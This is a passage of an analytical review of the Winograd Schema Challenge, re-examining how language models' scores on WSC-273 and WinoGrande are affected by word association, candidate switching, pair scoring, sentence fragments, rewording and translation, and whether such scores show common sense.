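Q is the product of the ratios for all the scored words. The models answer correctly when Q is greater than 1, and the words with the largest ratios contribute most to a right answer. With the invented probabilities used earlier for the trophy sentence, the ratio is 1.07 for "is", 1 for "too" and 1.67 for "big", the special word. Q is about 1.79, mostly because of "big".

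Trinh and Le found that the special word had one of the two largest ratios in 115 of 178 correctly answered questions, or 65%. The 178 are the combined correct answers of two ensembles. The first, of fourteen models, was used where the special word comes after the pronoun, and the word was in the top two in 97 of 133 cases. In other questions the special word comes before the pronoun, as in "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", whose twin has "comforted" instead of "yelled at". Partial scoring treats everything before the pronoun as given, so "yelled at" has no ratio. For these questions Trinh and Le used their six models trained on reversed text, and the special word was in the top two in 18 of 45 cases.

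They wrote that this "strongly indicates a correct understanding of the context", but they didn't say how often the special word would make the top two by chance. If m words follow the pronoun, and m is at least two, a random ranking puts the special word in the top two with probability 2 ÷ m. In the trophy sentence, three words follow the pronoun ("is too big"), so a random ranking would succeed two-thirds of the time, slightly more often than the models did overall. With one or two words, it would always succeed. With six, as in "was eager to speak it fluently", it would succeed one-third of the time.

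Whether 97 out of 133 is impressive therefore depends on how many words follow the pronoun in each sentence. If three words followed every pronoun, a random ranking would succeed about 89 times, and 97 would be unremarkable. If four words did, it would succeed about 67 times, and 97 would be strong evidence that the special word mattered more than its neighbours. Trinh and Le could have settled this by calculating the chance level for each question.

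A high ratio for the special word would also be weak evidence of knowledge. Words such as "is" and "too" fit either candidate about equally well, so the special word is often the only one that could strongly favor one candidate, whether the model relies on knowledge or on association. In the rejected schema about the racecar and the school bus, "fast" would have the largest ratio for a model that had learned only that "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

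### Questions that association can answer

Trichelair and colleagues looked for questions like the one about the racecar within WSC-273. They showed three annotators only the two candidates and the clause containing the pronoun, and asked whether one candidate was strongly associated with that clause while the other was not associated with it at all. If all three said yes, the researchers called the question associative. They found 37 such questions, 13.6% of the set. One comes from a schema in which a storm brings a tree down through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or, in the other twin, removed.

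People often talk about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so a program can answer "the roof" to the version with "repaired" without knowing anything about storms.

The association can also involve a whole phrase. In another question, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and "he will be moving out of it on Thursday." Kocijan and colleagues searched Google in 2021 and got a reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house". They accept that the 37 questions break the challenge's rule against word counts. They also note that an automated measure by Elazar and colleagues largely reproduced the annotators' labels.

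The numbers of correct answers in this table are calculated from Trichelair and colleagues' percentages. The GPT-2 results use partial scoring, and the web-search system is the one Emami and colleagues described in 2018.

| System | Associative questions (37) | Other questions (236) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 18.5 (50%) | 118 (50%) |
| One language model | 27 (73.0%) | 122 (51.7%) |
| Ten language models | 34 (91.9%) | 134 (56.8%) |
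| Fourteen language models | 31 (83.8%) | 143 (60.6%) |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 29 (78.4%) | 139 (58.9%) |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 34 (91.9%) | 155 (65.7%) |
| Web-search system | 18.5 (50.0%) | 137.5 (58.3%) |

Every language model did much better on the associative questions. But there are so few of these questions that leaving them out lowers the fourteen models' combined score by only about three points, from 63.7% to 60.6% (143 of the remaining 236). Random guessing would do at least that well less than once in a thousand attempts.

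The ensemble got 37.5 more questions right than a guesser would on average. Of these, 12.5 came from the associative questions and 25 from the others, so obvious associations account for about a third of the gain.

The associative questions account for most of the ensemble's lead over the web-search system, 12.5 of 18 questions. On the other 236 questions, the ensemble was only about five ahead, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This helps explain why the 2020 review by Kocijan and colleagues says the ensemble "mainly works well on the associative subset". That is a fair description of its lead over the web-search system, but it understates how far the ensemble was above chance on the other questions.

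With the four models trained on STORIES added to the original ten, the combined models answered nine more of the non-associative questions correctly and three fewer of the associative ones. So what the four models learned from text resembling the test wasn't mainly the kind of association that the annotators had noticed.

However, the other 236 questions are not free of association. Trichelair and colleagues required all three annotators to agree before counting a question as associative, and report that the annotators were divided on 42 sentences. A language model can also pick up regularities too faint for people to notice. The 60.6% is therefore an upper limit on how well the ensemble did without help from association.

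Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, measured how far simple association could go by itself. They used a standard statistic called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if two words occur near each other as often as their separate frequencies predict, and positive if they do so more often. A program that chose the candidate with the higher average PMI with the special word answered 54.4% of 285 Winograd sentences correctly. On the associative questions, it did almost as well as the language models that Abdou and colleagues tested, which were newer than Trinh and Le's. On the other questions, it did no better than chance. Association between single words therefore cannot explain the 60.6%, though association between longer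 phrases might explain some of it.

Abdou and colleagues' human participants were less accurate on the associative questions than on the others, whereas programs were more accurate on the associative ones. This suggests that people and programs were answering them in different ways.

### Switching the candidates

In their other test, Trichelair and colleagues swapped the two candidates. In one question, Emma doesn't pass the ball to Janie, even though "she" could see that the other player was open. In the switched version, Janie doesn't pass the ball to Emma. "She" is the player with the ball, so the correct answer changes from Emma to Janie. A program that favours the name "Emma" gives the same answer both times and must be wrong once.

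Many questions no longer work when the candidates are switched. For example, a sentence in which Sam has broken both his ankles and is walking with crutches becomes one in which he has broken both his crutches and is walking with ankles. Trichelair and colleagues therefore made the switches automatically and asked three native English speakers, none of whom knew the Winograd test, whether each new sentence was still clear and called for the same reasoning. All three approved 131 of the 273 questions. Their agreement score was 0.96, compared with 0.79 for the annotators who judged association, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

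The researchers then measured accuracy on these questions before and after the switch. They also calculated a consistency score, the share of the 131 questions on which the system changed its answer, as it should.

These figures also reveal how often a system was right both times. Because the switch reverses the correct answer, a system that changes its answer is either right both times or wrong both times. One that repeats its answer is right exactly once. It follows that:

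Right both times = (right before + right after + answers changed − 131) ÷ 2

For the fourteen models this gives (83 + 70 + 58 − 131) ÷ 2, or 40. The table's last column shows the result for each system.

| System | Before switching | After switching | Consistency score | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33 |
| One language model | 55.0% | 54.2% | 56.5% | 43 |
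| Ten language models | 58.8% | 49.6% | 43.5% | 34 |
| Fourteen language models | 63.4% | 53.4% | 44.3% | 40 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 59.5% | 52.7% | 48.9% | 40 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 67.9% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 61 |
| Web-search system | 58.8% | 58.8% | 90.1% | about 70 |

The accuracy of the fourteen-model ensemble fell by ten percentage points after the switch, to 53.4%. That is indistinguishable from chance, since random guessing would score at least as high about one time in four. On 73 of the 131 questions, the ensemble chose the same name in both versions, even though the two people had exchanged roles. A reader who understood the sentences would almost never do this. Much of the ensemble's success on the original questions therefore depended on which name was in which role.

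The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. The ensemble answered 43 questions correctly only before the switch and 30 only after it. If switching made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in six. The low consistency score is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on whether the original or the switched questions happened to be easier for the models.

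The ensemble's answers were not all arbitrary either. On the 58 questions where it changed its answer, it was right both times on 40 and wrong both times on 18. If it had ignored who did what, we would expect a roughly even split, and a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. This calculation treats the questions as unrelated, although many are twins. If 18 of the 40 successes were accidents, matching the 18 failures, the models seem to have followed the roles correctly on about 22 questions, or one in six.

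It is less clear why the ensemble did so well on the original wording. A fixed preference for certain names can't be the reason, because the twins cancel it out. Trichelair and colleagues suggest that the ensemble was overfitted to the test, meaning it suited these particular questions but not questions of this kind in general. Choices Trinh and Le made after seeing results on the original questions could have caused this. STORIES isn't the whole explanation, since the ten models trained without it lost nine points after the switch.

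### What a consistency score can miss

The web-search system had by far the highest consistency score because of its design. *A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning* explains that the system's search queries leave out the candidates and use only the words for what happens to them. For a question about someone who tried to call someone else, it might find the sentence "He tried to call her but she wasn't available", in which the unavailable person is the one being called. The system then picks the candidate with the same role in the question, so switching the names switches its answer.

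Trichelair and colleagues call the system fully consistent by definition, but it scored 90.1% on consistency because they assumed that it would change its answer only half the time when it had to guess. It answered only 58.8% of the switchable questions correctly. A consistent system uses the candidates' roles but may still choose the wrong one.

A program that always picked the first candidate would also score 100% on consistency, because switching the names puts a different one first. The test can therefore detect a preference for a name but not for a position.

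Abdou and colleagues found this kind of preference in BERT, a model that fills in hidden words. They hid the special word, which makes the twins identical and leaves the question without a right answer. A system with no preference would choose each candidate about half the time. On the switchable questions, BERT chose the second candidate 67% of the time before the switch and 70% after it. When the researchers put the sentences into the passive voice, BERT mostly chose the first candidate. They concluded that it preferred whichever candidate was the object of the verb.

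This preference often outweighed the special word. In one schema, Alice is looking for her friend Jade in a crowd, and "she" either always has good luck or always wears a red turban. BERT gave Alice a much higher probability in both versions, which was right for the luck but wrong for the turban. Abdou and colleagues compared the 15% of questions on which BERT most strongly favoured the right candidate with the 15% on which it most strongly favoured the wrong one. Between 50% and 60% of the examples in the two groups overlapped like this, with one version of a schema in each group. So a high probability for the right candidate was poor evidence that BERT had used the special word. Nobody has reported this experiment for Trinh and Le's models, so it's unclear whether they shared the preference.

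### Why the larger GPT-2 did better

Of the language models Trichelair and colleagues tested, only the larger GPT-2 scores clearly above chance after switching. They don't explain why, but their results contain two clues.

Consistency also depends on the scoring rule. The same model's consistency score was 63.4% with partial scoring but 45.0% with full scoring, which includes the probability of the candidate itself. For the smaller GPT-2, the figures were 48.9% and 26.7%. One would expect this gap if some names are more common than others, because full scoring gives a common name an advantage in both versions of a sentence, so the model tends to choose it whatever its role.

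The other clue comes from comparing the two models, which learned from the same text, though the larger has more than six times as many parameters. A switched sentence contains the same words as the original in a different order, so a model can change its answer for a good reason only if it keeps track of who did what to whom. The larger model changed its answer on 83 questions, 61 of which it answered correctly both times and 22 wrongly both times. The smaller model changed its answer on 64, with 40 correct both times and 24 wrong both times. This suggests that the larger model was better at relating the pronoun to the roles in the sentence. It may also have stored more knowledge about what people in those roles tend to do, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

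BERT's size apparently made a difference only after the model was trained on pronoun questions. Ruan and colleagues tested two sizes of BERT before any such training, and both scored 52.0% on WSC-273. After they trained the models on Rahman and Ng's questions, the larger one answered both versions correctly on 64.9% of the switchable questions and the smaller one on 53.4%.

### Later models on the same tests

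Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues ran both tests on BERT and the first GPT in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019). In *Align, Mask and Select* (2019), Zhi-Xiu Ye and colleagues ran them on their version of BERT, which had been trained on sentences chosen with ConceptNet.

| Model | Associative | Other | Before switching | After switching | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
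| First GPT | 73.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% | 51.9% | 46.6% |
| First GPT, further training | 81.1% | 65.3% | 66.4% | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| BERT, Kocijan and colleagues, further training | 75.7% | 72.0% | 73.2% | 71.0% | 55.0% |
| BERT, Ruan and colleagues, further training | 81.1% | 69.5% | 74.1% | 72.5% | 86.3% |
| BERT, Ye and colleagues, further training | 86.5% | 73.7% | 74.8% | 73.3% | 86.3% |

The first GPT is the closest in date to Trinh and Le's models, and without further training it had the same weaknesses. It did well on associative questions but scored close to chance on the others and after the switch.

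The three BERT models, by contrast, scored around 70% or more on the questions that association can't easily answer, and switching the candidates lowered their scores by only one or two points. But researchers had trained these models on pronoun questions, so the results don't test Trinh and Le's claim about what a model can learn from ordinary text alone.

Ruan and colleagues' paper lists 66.4% for its model in a column headed "Consistent", but this is the share of questions the model answered correctly both before and after the switch, which is a stricter measure than consistency. The model got 97 questions right before the switch, 95 after, and 87 both times, so it must have changed its answer on 113, or 86.3%. *Align, Mask and Select* prints the 66.4% next to its own model's 86.3%, which makes that model look far more consistent, although the two are equal when measured in the same way.

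Kocijan and colleagues' BERT was much less consistent than either, despite being about as accurate. It was right both times on 65 questions, only before the switch on 31, only after it on 28, and wrong both times on 7. A system can therefore get different questions right after a switch while keeping its accuracy, so comparing the two accuracies alone would not reveal the inconsistency. They described such inconsistency as a general property of language models, but the other two BERT models show that training can largely remove it.

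They also found signs that training on complete pairs helps. They trained one copy of their model on half of Rahman and Ng's questions, one twin from each pair, and another copy on the same number of questions in complete pairs. The copy trained on complete pairs answered 70.3% of WSC-273 correctly, compared with 66.3% for the other, and its consistency score was 56.5%, compared with 51.1%. The differences are small, but they make sense. When the training includes both twins, a preference for one candidate is wrong half the time, so training discourages it.

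The overall scores of the strongest models since then limit how much a fixed preference can matter. A model that gives the same answer to both twins gets one of them wrong. GPT-3 made 32 errors on WSC-273, so it can have done this on at most 32 of the roughly 136 schemas. A model could still have memorised the original questions and fail on switched ones. Trichelair and colleagues put their switched questions online, where later models could have memorised them too, so ruling this out today would require switching the candidates in newly written schemas.

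Current models are still sensitive to harmless changes in a question. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested the effect of small alterations to questions on a range of benchmarks and found that leading commercial models lost about as much accuracy as openly available ones. Changes to the surface form of the text reduced accuracy the most. Such a loss may have causes other than a preferred candidate, but it means that a high score on one wording of a question still doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

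## Scoring twins together, cutting the sentence and rewording it

Besides checking for word association and preferred candidates, researchers have tried three stricter methods since 2018. They have given credit only when a model answers both sentences in a pair correctly, deleted the part of the sentence that a reader needs to answer the question, and changed the wording. They used all three on models newer than Trinh and Le's, so the results mostly concern what a Winograd score measures in general. The 2018 models were tested this way only once more, on the WinoGrande questions, and scored close to chance.

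### Credit only for complete pairs

A program that uses common sense to pick the trophy as the thing too big to fit in the suitcase should also pick the suitcase as the thing too small to hold the trophy. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore used the pair score, which gives a program one point for a schema only if it answers both twins correctly. Abdou and colleagues had used the same measure in 2020.

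If a program guesses each twin separately, it has a 1 in 2 chance on each, so it gets both right ½ × ½ = ¼ of the time. But 25% is not the lowest score that a program without any knowledge can get:

| What the program does | Accuracy on single questions | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses each twin separately | 50% | 25% |
| Always keeps the same candidate | 50% | 0% |
| Always changes candidate, in a random direction | 50% | 50% |

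Every schema ends in one of three ways: both answers right, both wrong, or the same candidate chosen twice, which gives one right answer. The two published figures are therefore enough to work out the rest:

Same candidate twice = 2 × (accuracy − pair score)

Both wrong = 1 + pair score − 2 × accuracy

If a model's accuracy is at least 50% and its pair score is below 25%, it must have chosen the same candidate for both twins in more than half of the schemas, which is a systematic preference rather than random guessing.

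Elazar and colleagues applied the pair score to RoBERTa-large after training it on WinoGrande. The model answered 244 of 272 single questions correctly (89.7%), but it got both twins right in 108 of 136 schemas, a pair score of 79.4%. It therefore got exactly one twin right in each of the other 28 schemas, by choosing the same candidate both times.

The ten-point drop is less damaging than it looks, because the stricter marking explains nearly all of it. A program as accurate as RoBERTa, but with its errors spread at random, would have a pair score of about 80%. RoBERTa still answered both twins correctly in four schemas out of five.

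Trinh and Le did not report a pair score. Their ensemble got 174 answers right, so its pair score must be between about 27% and 64%, and would be near 41% if its errors were random. Even at the low end, the special word changed the ensemble's answer in the right direction in more than a quarter of the schemas.

### Answering from part of the sentence

Elazar and colleagues also removed the information that a reader would use. In one version they deleted both candidates, which leaves "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. They expected people to fail at this, and took any score above chance as a sign of artefacts. The table gives the pair scores of the same trained RoBERTa:

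| Text shown to the model | WSC-273 | WSC-273 without associative questions | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 79.4% | 79.1% | 58.5% |
| Candidates deleted | 40.4% | 34.4% | 31.0% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 33.9% | 25.0% | 22.3% |

The 33.9% corresponds to 41 of 121 schemas. Since the model also answered 64.9% of the single questions correctly, it must have got both twins wrong in only 5 schemas. If the fragment had been useless, the model should have got both twins right about as often as it got both wrong. The evidence for artefacts is therefore stronger than the nine-point excess over 25% suggests.

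Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method, which reuses the part of RoBERTa that predicts hidden words. The pair scores fell to 29.8% with the candidates deleted and to 22.3% with only the part containing the pronoun, which they described as random. But from the pronoun's part alone, this model still answered 59.1% of single questions correctly. It got both twins right in 27 schemas and both wrong in 5, a split that guessing would produce less than once in ten thousand attempts. It usually chose the same candidate for both twins, which lowered its pair score and hid the artefacts.

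On WinoGrande, by contrast, the paired score of 31.0% with the candidates deleted looks better than chance, but accuracy on single questions was only 53.1%. The model got both twins right in about 86 schemas and both wrong in about 69, a difference that could easily be luck. So there is little sign that these fragments give away the answers in WinoGrande.

A correct answer to a cut sentence can sometimes come from common sense rather than an artefact, so the 40.4% probably overstates the problem. Someone who reads "doesn't fit into because it is too large" and has to choose between a trophy and a suitcase can reason that suitcases hold things and trophies usually don't. The version that keeps only the pronoun's part of the sentence is a cleaner test because it doesn't mention fitting. RoBERTa still answered both trophy twins correctly on that version, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that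 it had memorised this much-quoted example.

### How WinoGrande was built and filtered

In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) set out to make a larger test with fewer artefacts. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk 40 cents for each pair of twins. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long, and the twins had to share at least 70% of their words. To stop workers from repeating themselves, each pair also had to include a word from a randomly chosen article on WikiHow, a how-to website.

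This produced 77,000 questions, and three other workers checked each one. A question passed if most of them chose the intended answer, if they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and if the words around the pronoun did not give the answer away. About 53,000 passed. Sakaguchi and colleagues then ran a filter called AFLITE:

1. Train RoBERTa on 5,000 of the questions, check it on another 1,000, and discard all 6,000.
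2. Use this model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into a list of numbers.
3. Train 64 simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions, and let each one predict the answers to the rest.
4. For each question, calculate the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest shares, but only those with a share of at least 75%.
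6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until a round removes fewer than 500 questions.

The filter left 12,282 questions. In one pair it removed, William could only climb beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak (or strong). The negative word, "weak", goes with the person described negatively, and "strong" goes with the other. A check for associations between particular words can miss this kind of pattern. In a pair it kept, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less (or more) time to get ready for school.

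Sakaguchi and colleagues tested Trinh and Le's ensemble on the filtered questions. It scored 53.0% on the 1,267 validation questions and 50.9% on the 1,767 test questions. On the test questions, the web-search system scored 49.6%, RoBERTa 79.1% and people 94%.

The 50.9% shows that whatever the 2018 models had learned did not carry over to these questions, but it doesn't establish that artefacts explain their score on WSC-273. AFLITE removes a question when simple classifiers can answer it from RoBERTa's representation. If that representation contained real knowledge about climbing walls, the filter would also remove questions that depend on that knowledge. The remaining questions are hard for language models partly because Sakaguchi and colleagues used a language model to select them.

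### Questions that break the schema rules

The filter also often removed one twin and kept the other, which takes away the protection that pairs give. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of questions left without a twin at about a third, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Elazar and colleagues' figures support the higher count, since only 568 of the 1,267 validation questions had a twin.

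The questions without twins also seem to be easier. Elazar and colleagues' RoBERTa answered 78.3% of all validation questions correctly but only 71.5% of those with twins, so it must have scored about 84% on the others.

Kocijan and colleagues complain that many WinoGrande items are not Winograd schemas, because of the missing twins and the badly written questions that the filter let through. Later researchers who checked the questions one by one found similar faults. Gevers and colleagues rejected 82 of the validation questions (6.5%) for reasons such as bad grammar and word association. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues translated the 1,767 test questions by hand and found that 89 were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

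If about 5% of the questions have no clear answer or are marked with the wrong one, even a reader who understood every sentence would lose a few points. This matters little for a model that scores 51% or 79%, but it makes small differences between scores above 90% hard to interpret.

### Hiding the special word

The RoBERTa results above come from a model trained on thousands of similar questions. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a 2019 relative of BERT) to find out what they had learned from ordinary text alone. Trinh and Le's claim is also about what models learn from such text.

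Such models process text in pieces, and a rare word may take several. If "trophy" is one piece and "suitcase" is two, comparing their probabilities is unfair. Elazar and colleagues therefore replaced the pronoun with the correct candidate and hid the special word. The model received "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too" followed by a blank, and chose between "large" and "small". For the twin, "the brown suitcase" replaced the pronoun instead.

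This works only if each special word is a single piece. The published percentages correspond to 92 pairs from WSC-273 and 144 from WinoGrande. The "right / wrong" columns give the number of pairs in which the model got both twins right and the number in which it got both wrong, calculated from those percentages.

| Model | WSC-273 pair score | Right / wrong | WinoGrande pair score | Right / wrong |
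|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 23 / 23 | 25% | 36 / 36 |
| ALBERT-base | 13.0% | 12 / 2 | 7.6% | 11 / 3 |
| BERT-base | 15.2% | 14 / 2 | 11.1% | 16 / 7 |
| BERT-large | 23.9% | 22 / 1 | 12.5% | 18 / 2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 27.2% | 25 / 1 | 14.6% | 21 / 3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 47.8% | 44 / 0 | 12.5% | 18 / 4 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 57.6% | 53 / 0 | 20.8% | 30 / 5 |

### Whether the models "perform randomly"

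Elazar and colleagues concluded that all the models they considered "perform randomly" under this test. The WSC-273 results for the two strongest models contradict this. ALBERT-xxlarge scored more than twice the chance level, and its pair score was still 54.8% without the associative questions. Elazar and colleagues acknowledged that these two models did well, but discounted the results because WSC-273 contains many artefacts, and treated WinoGrande as the better measure.

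The WinoGrande results also differ from guessing. ALBERT-xxlarge chose the same special word for both twins in 109 of the 144 pairs, compared with about 72 expected from guessing. In the 35 pairs where it changed its answer, it was right on both twins in 30 and wrong on both in 5. Guessing would produce a split that uneven about once in 90,000 attempts. When the other models changed their answers, they were also right on both twins far more often than wrong on both.

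A likely reason for the low pair scores is that one special word is often more common than the other. These invented probabilities are the ones from the earlier trophy example, except that "small" is now half as probable:

| Special word | After "the trophy is too" | After "the suitcase is too" |
|---|---|---|
| big | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| small | 0.004 | 0.0075 |

The hidden-word test compares the numbers in each column. "Big" has the higher number in both columns, so the model fails the pair. Partial scoring in effect compares the numbers in each row. The trophy has the higher number for "big" and the suitcase for "small", so the same model passes with the same probabilities. Hiding the special word brings back the advantage for common words that partial scoring removes.

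Elazar and colleagues tested whether their new format was harder by training RoBERTa on WinoGrande in both formats. Its pair score was 65.0% in the new format, which hides the special word, and 55.9% in the usual one. They inferred that the new format should, if anything, raise the scores of models without this training. But training can teach a model to stop favouring the more common word, so the comparison doesn't show how hard the new format is for those models.

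They also trained the models on increasing numbers of questions and found that pair scores rose slowly, which they took as evidence that the knowledge came from the training questions. For example, a training question in which something made of steel is harder than something made of wood might help a model with the WSC-273 question about a steel ball crashing through a table, but it wouldn't teach the model anything about styrofoam.

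After training on 10,000 questions, BERT's pair score rose from 8.7% to 31.9%, but its accuracy on single questions slipped from 53.0% to 51.4%. It had learned to change its answer between twins more often, but not to choose the right answer more often. ALBERT's pair score rose from 17% to 53% with just 2,000 questions. A model can't learn much about the world from so few questions, so ALBERT probably had some of the relevant knowledge already and learned from the questions how to use it. Elazar and colleagues mention this possibility but don't settle it.

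Kocijan and colleagues reply that the study focused on systems trained with labelled answers, so it doesn't cover the later successes of systems trained on text alone. This objection is fair for the pair scores and cut sentences, but less so for the hidden-word test, which used models that weren't trained with labelled answers. Those models were all small compared with GPT-3, however.

GPT-3, which learned from text alone, made so few errors on WSC-273 that its pair score must be at least about 75%. Elazar and colleagues call its results "rather impressive" but warn about leakage. Their study gives good reasons to distrust a high score from a model trained on similar questions, but it doesn't show that models learn no common sense from ordinary text.

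### Seven changes that keep the answer

Abdou and colleagues reworded the Winograd questions in ways that leave the correct answer alone. One original is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." They made seven kinds of change:

- the tense ("Sid is explaining his theory")
- the number of people ("Sid and Johnny" and "Mark and Andrew")
- their gender ("Lucy explained her theory to Emma")
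- the voice ("The theory was explained by Sid")
- an added clause about the first candidate
- an added adverb ("Sid diligently explained")
- different names, or synonyms for things

They then tested models and people on the original sentences and on about 1,760 changed ones. The human answers are majority votes of three online workers. The last column shows how often each system gave the same answer before and after a change.

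| System | Original accuracy | Average accuracy after changes | Same answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.8% | 60.4% | 81.4% |
| XLNet | 64.6% | 61.6% | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa | 69.8% | 64.3% | 79.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande | 88.4% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| People | 97.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

The models without further training lost little accuracy, but their accuracy was low to begin with. How often they changed their answers is more revealing. When the people in a sentence changed gender, which mostly meant new names, RoBERTa gave the same answer only 61.3% of the time, and its accuracy was 53.6%. Humans gave the same answer 92.9% of the time. Whether the speaker is Sid or Lucy doesn't affect who convinces whom, so RoBERTa's choice must often have depended on the names.

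People had more trouble with the passive voice and added clauses, which make sentences harder to follow. Some of the new sentences were also clumsy, such as one that begins "Sid, which we had seen on the discussion panel with Chris". Part of the drop in human accuracy may therefore come from poor writing.

Keeping the same answer is not, on its own, evidence of understanding. The simple word-association program that Abdou and colleagues used for comparison kept its answer every time for six of the seven changes, but was right only about 54% of the time. RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande is more impressive because its answers were both steady and highly accurate. Abdou and colleagues found that about 2,600 training questions substantially raised both steadiness and accuracy, whereas 640 left the model close to guessing. They point out that people don't need such training.

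### Paraphrases and translations in 2025

Gevers and colleagues applied the same idea to larger models in WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande's validation questions in which the blank comes last. A rewording of this kind for the trophy sentence might end "because the thing that is too big is the", followed by the blank. Five language models suggested rewordings, and the researchers picked the best one for each question and corrected 433 by hand. They did the same for a sample of 100 questions from the original Winograd set. These are some of the accuracies:

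| Model | WinoGrande, original | WinoGrande, reworded | Winograd sample, original | Winograd sample, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion parameters | 78% | 70% | 88% | 66% |
| LLaMA 1, 30 billion | 76% | 64% | 92% | 62% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 74% | 68% | 86% | 58% |
| OPT, 66 billion | 69% | 58% | 82% | 58% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 63% | 52% | 79% | 49% |

Every model did worse on the reworded validation questions, whether they required physical, social or numerical knowledge. Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande scores overestimate the models' ability to reason. Memorisation may explain some of the larger drop on the Winograd sample, but it is a poor explanation for the drop on WinoGrande, because most models also did worse on reworded test questions whose answers had never been public.

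However, Gevers and colleagues also switched from partial scoring to scoring the candidate itself. A similar switch lowered GPT-2's score on WSC-273 by five or six points, so the scoring change alone could account for a good part of the drops of 6 to 12 points on WinoGrande in the table. In 2020, Liu and colleagues had found an even larger effect when they changed only how they posed the question and trained the model to answer it. RoBERTa's typical accuracy on one version of the Winograd test rose from about 65% to 86%. Gevers and colleagues plan a version that changes the wording but keeps partial scoring, which would separate the effect of the wording from that of the scoring.

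The rewordings may also be harder to read. Three annotators checked 100 of them and all three accepted 85, but they judged only the grammar and the position of the blank, not whether the answer was still obvious. Without human scores on the new sentences, it is hard to tell how much of the drop in scores is due to weaknesses in the models.

Translating a question changes it more drastically than rewording it, since every word is replaced. Ojastu and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on their Estonian version of WinoGrande, which also uses Estonian names. Overall, the models did only slightly worse than on the English questions, so their success can't depend mainly on having seen the English sentences. The translators had corrected the 89 faulty questions, which may have raised the Estonian scores a little.

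The models did notably worse on versions that OpenAI's models had translated, but many of those questions were flawed. Up to 15% of the questions that needed no correction or adaptation had lost their original meaning. In another question, about whether beans or meat made a girl full, the Estonian verb was singular, which revealed the answer.

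## Arguing from a score to understanding

Even if luck, leakage and shortcuts explained none of a model's score, getting from the score to common sense would take a further argument. Its premises are:

1. Nothing can answer Winograd questions reliably without commonsense reasoning.
2. The models answered them reliably.
3. The questions are a broad sample of common sense.

The first two premises imply that the models used commonsense reasoning on the test. All three together imply that the models have common sense in general. If a premise is false, the models might still have common sense, but the score doesn't prove it.

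### Why the founders thought the questions required thinking

Levesque and colleagues based the first premise on the twins. In one of their schemas, Joan makes sure to thank Susan for all the help she had "given" or, in the twin, "received". The two verbs occur in statistically similar contexts, yet exchanging them changes who "she" is. A reader therefore has to work out what is going on, using the fact that people thank those who have helped them. In the councilmen schema, Levesque and colleagues found it "wildly implausible" that a program could use statistics about "feared" and "advocated" to determine when to switch its answer. The only explanation they saw for how people do it was that people use what they already know.

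Bennett reached a similar conclusion from his study of the councilmen sentence. He judged that understanding it requires detailed commonsense knowledge, special methods of inference and a rich ontology (a scheme of what kinds of things exist and how they are related). But he was working out how to derive the answer by explicit reasoning, so his analysis can't rule out that a program finds the answer another way.

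The philosopher John Searle had argued that correct behaviour doesn't require understanding. He imagined someone who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without knowing any Chinese. The founders replied that a system that produced such complex behaviour without understanding would almost certainly be too big to fit inside the universe. Their reply is more convincing for free conversation, where the possible exchanges are practically endless, than for a choice between two nouns. An answer key to WSC-273 fits on a page. It wouldn't help with new questions, but each of those also has only two possible answers, so even a crude method will get many right.

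The founders had noticed this kind of problem in another test, the captcha, which asks people to read distorted digits. Reading them takes a person some mental effort, but a program trained on a huge database of distorted digits might do as well. The founders thought the task was too limited to support a general conclusion about such a program. They believed that Winograd questions avoided the problem because they can be about almost anything.

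### Hofstadter's warning and the founders' retreat

Others doubted this from the start. On 5 February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter emailed Davis, predicting that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without solving the problem of understanding. He liked Winograd's sentence but considered it one type of example among thousands. He feared that a prize for this one type would attract clever engineers to a narrow problem and do nothing to solve the general one.

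Vid Kocijan and colleagues, who publish the email in their 2022 history, record similar warnings from other researchers. In April 2011 Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the BERT system that scored 72.5% in 2019. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the founders whether passing this test alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the doubters were right.

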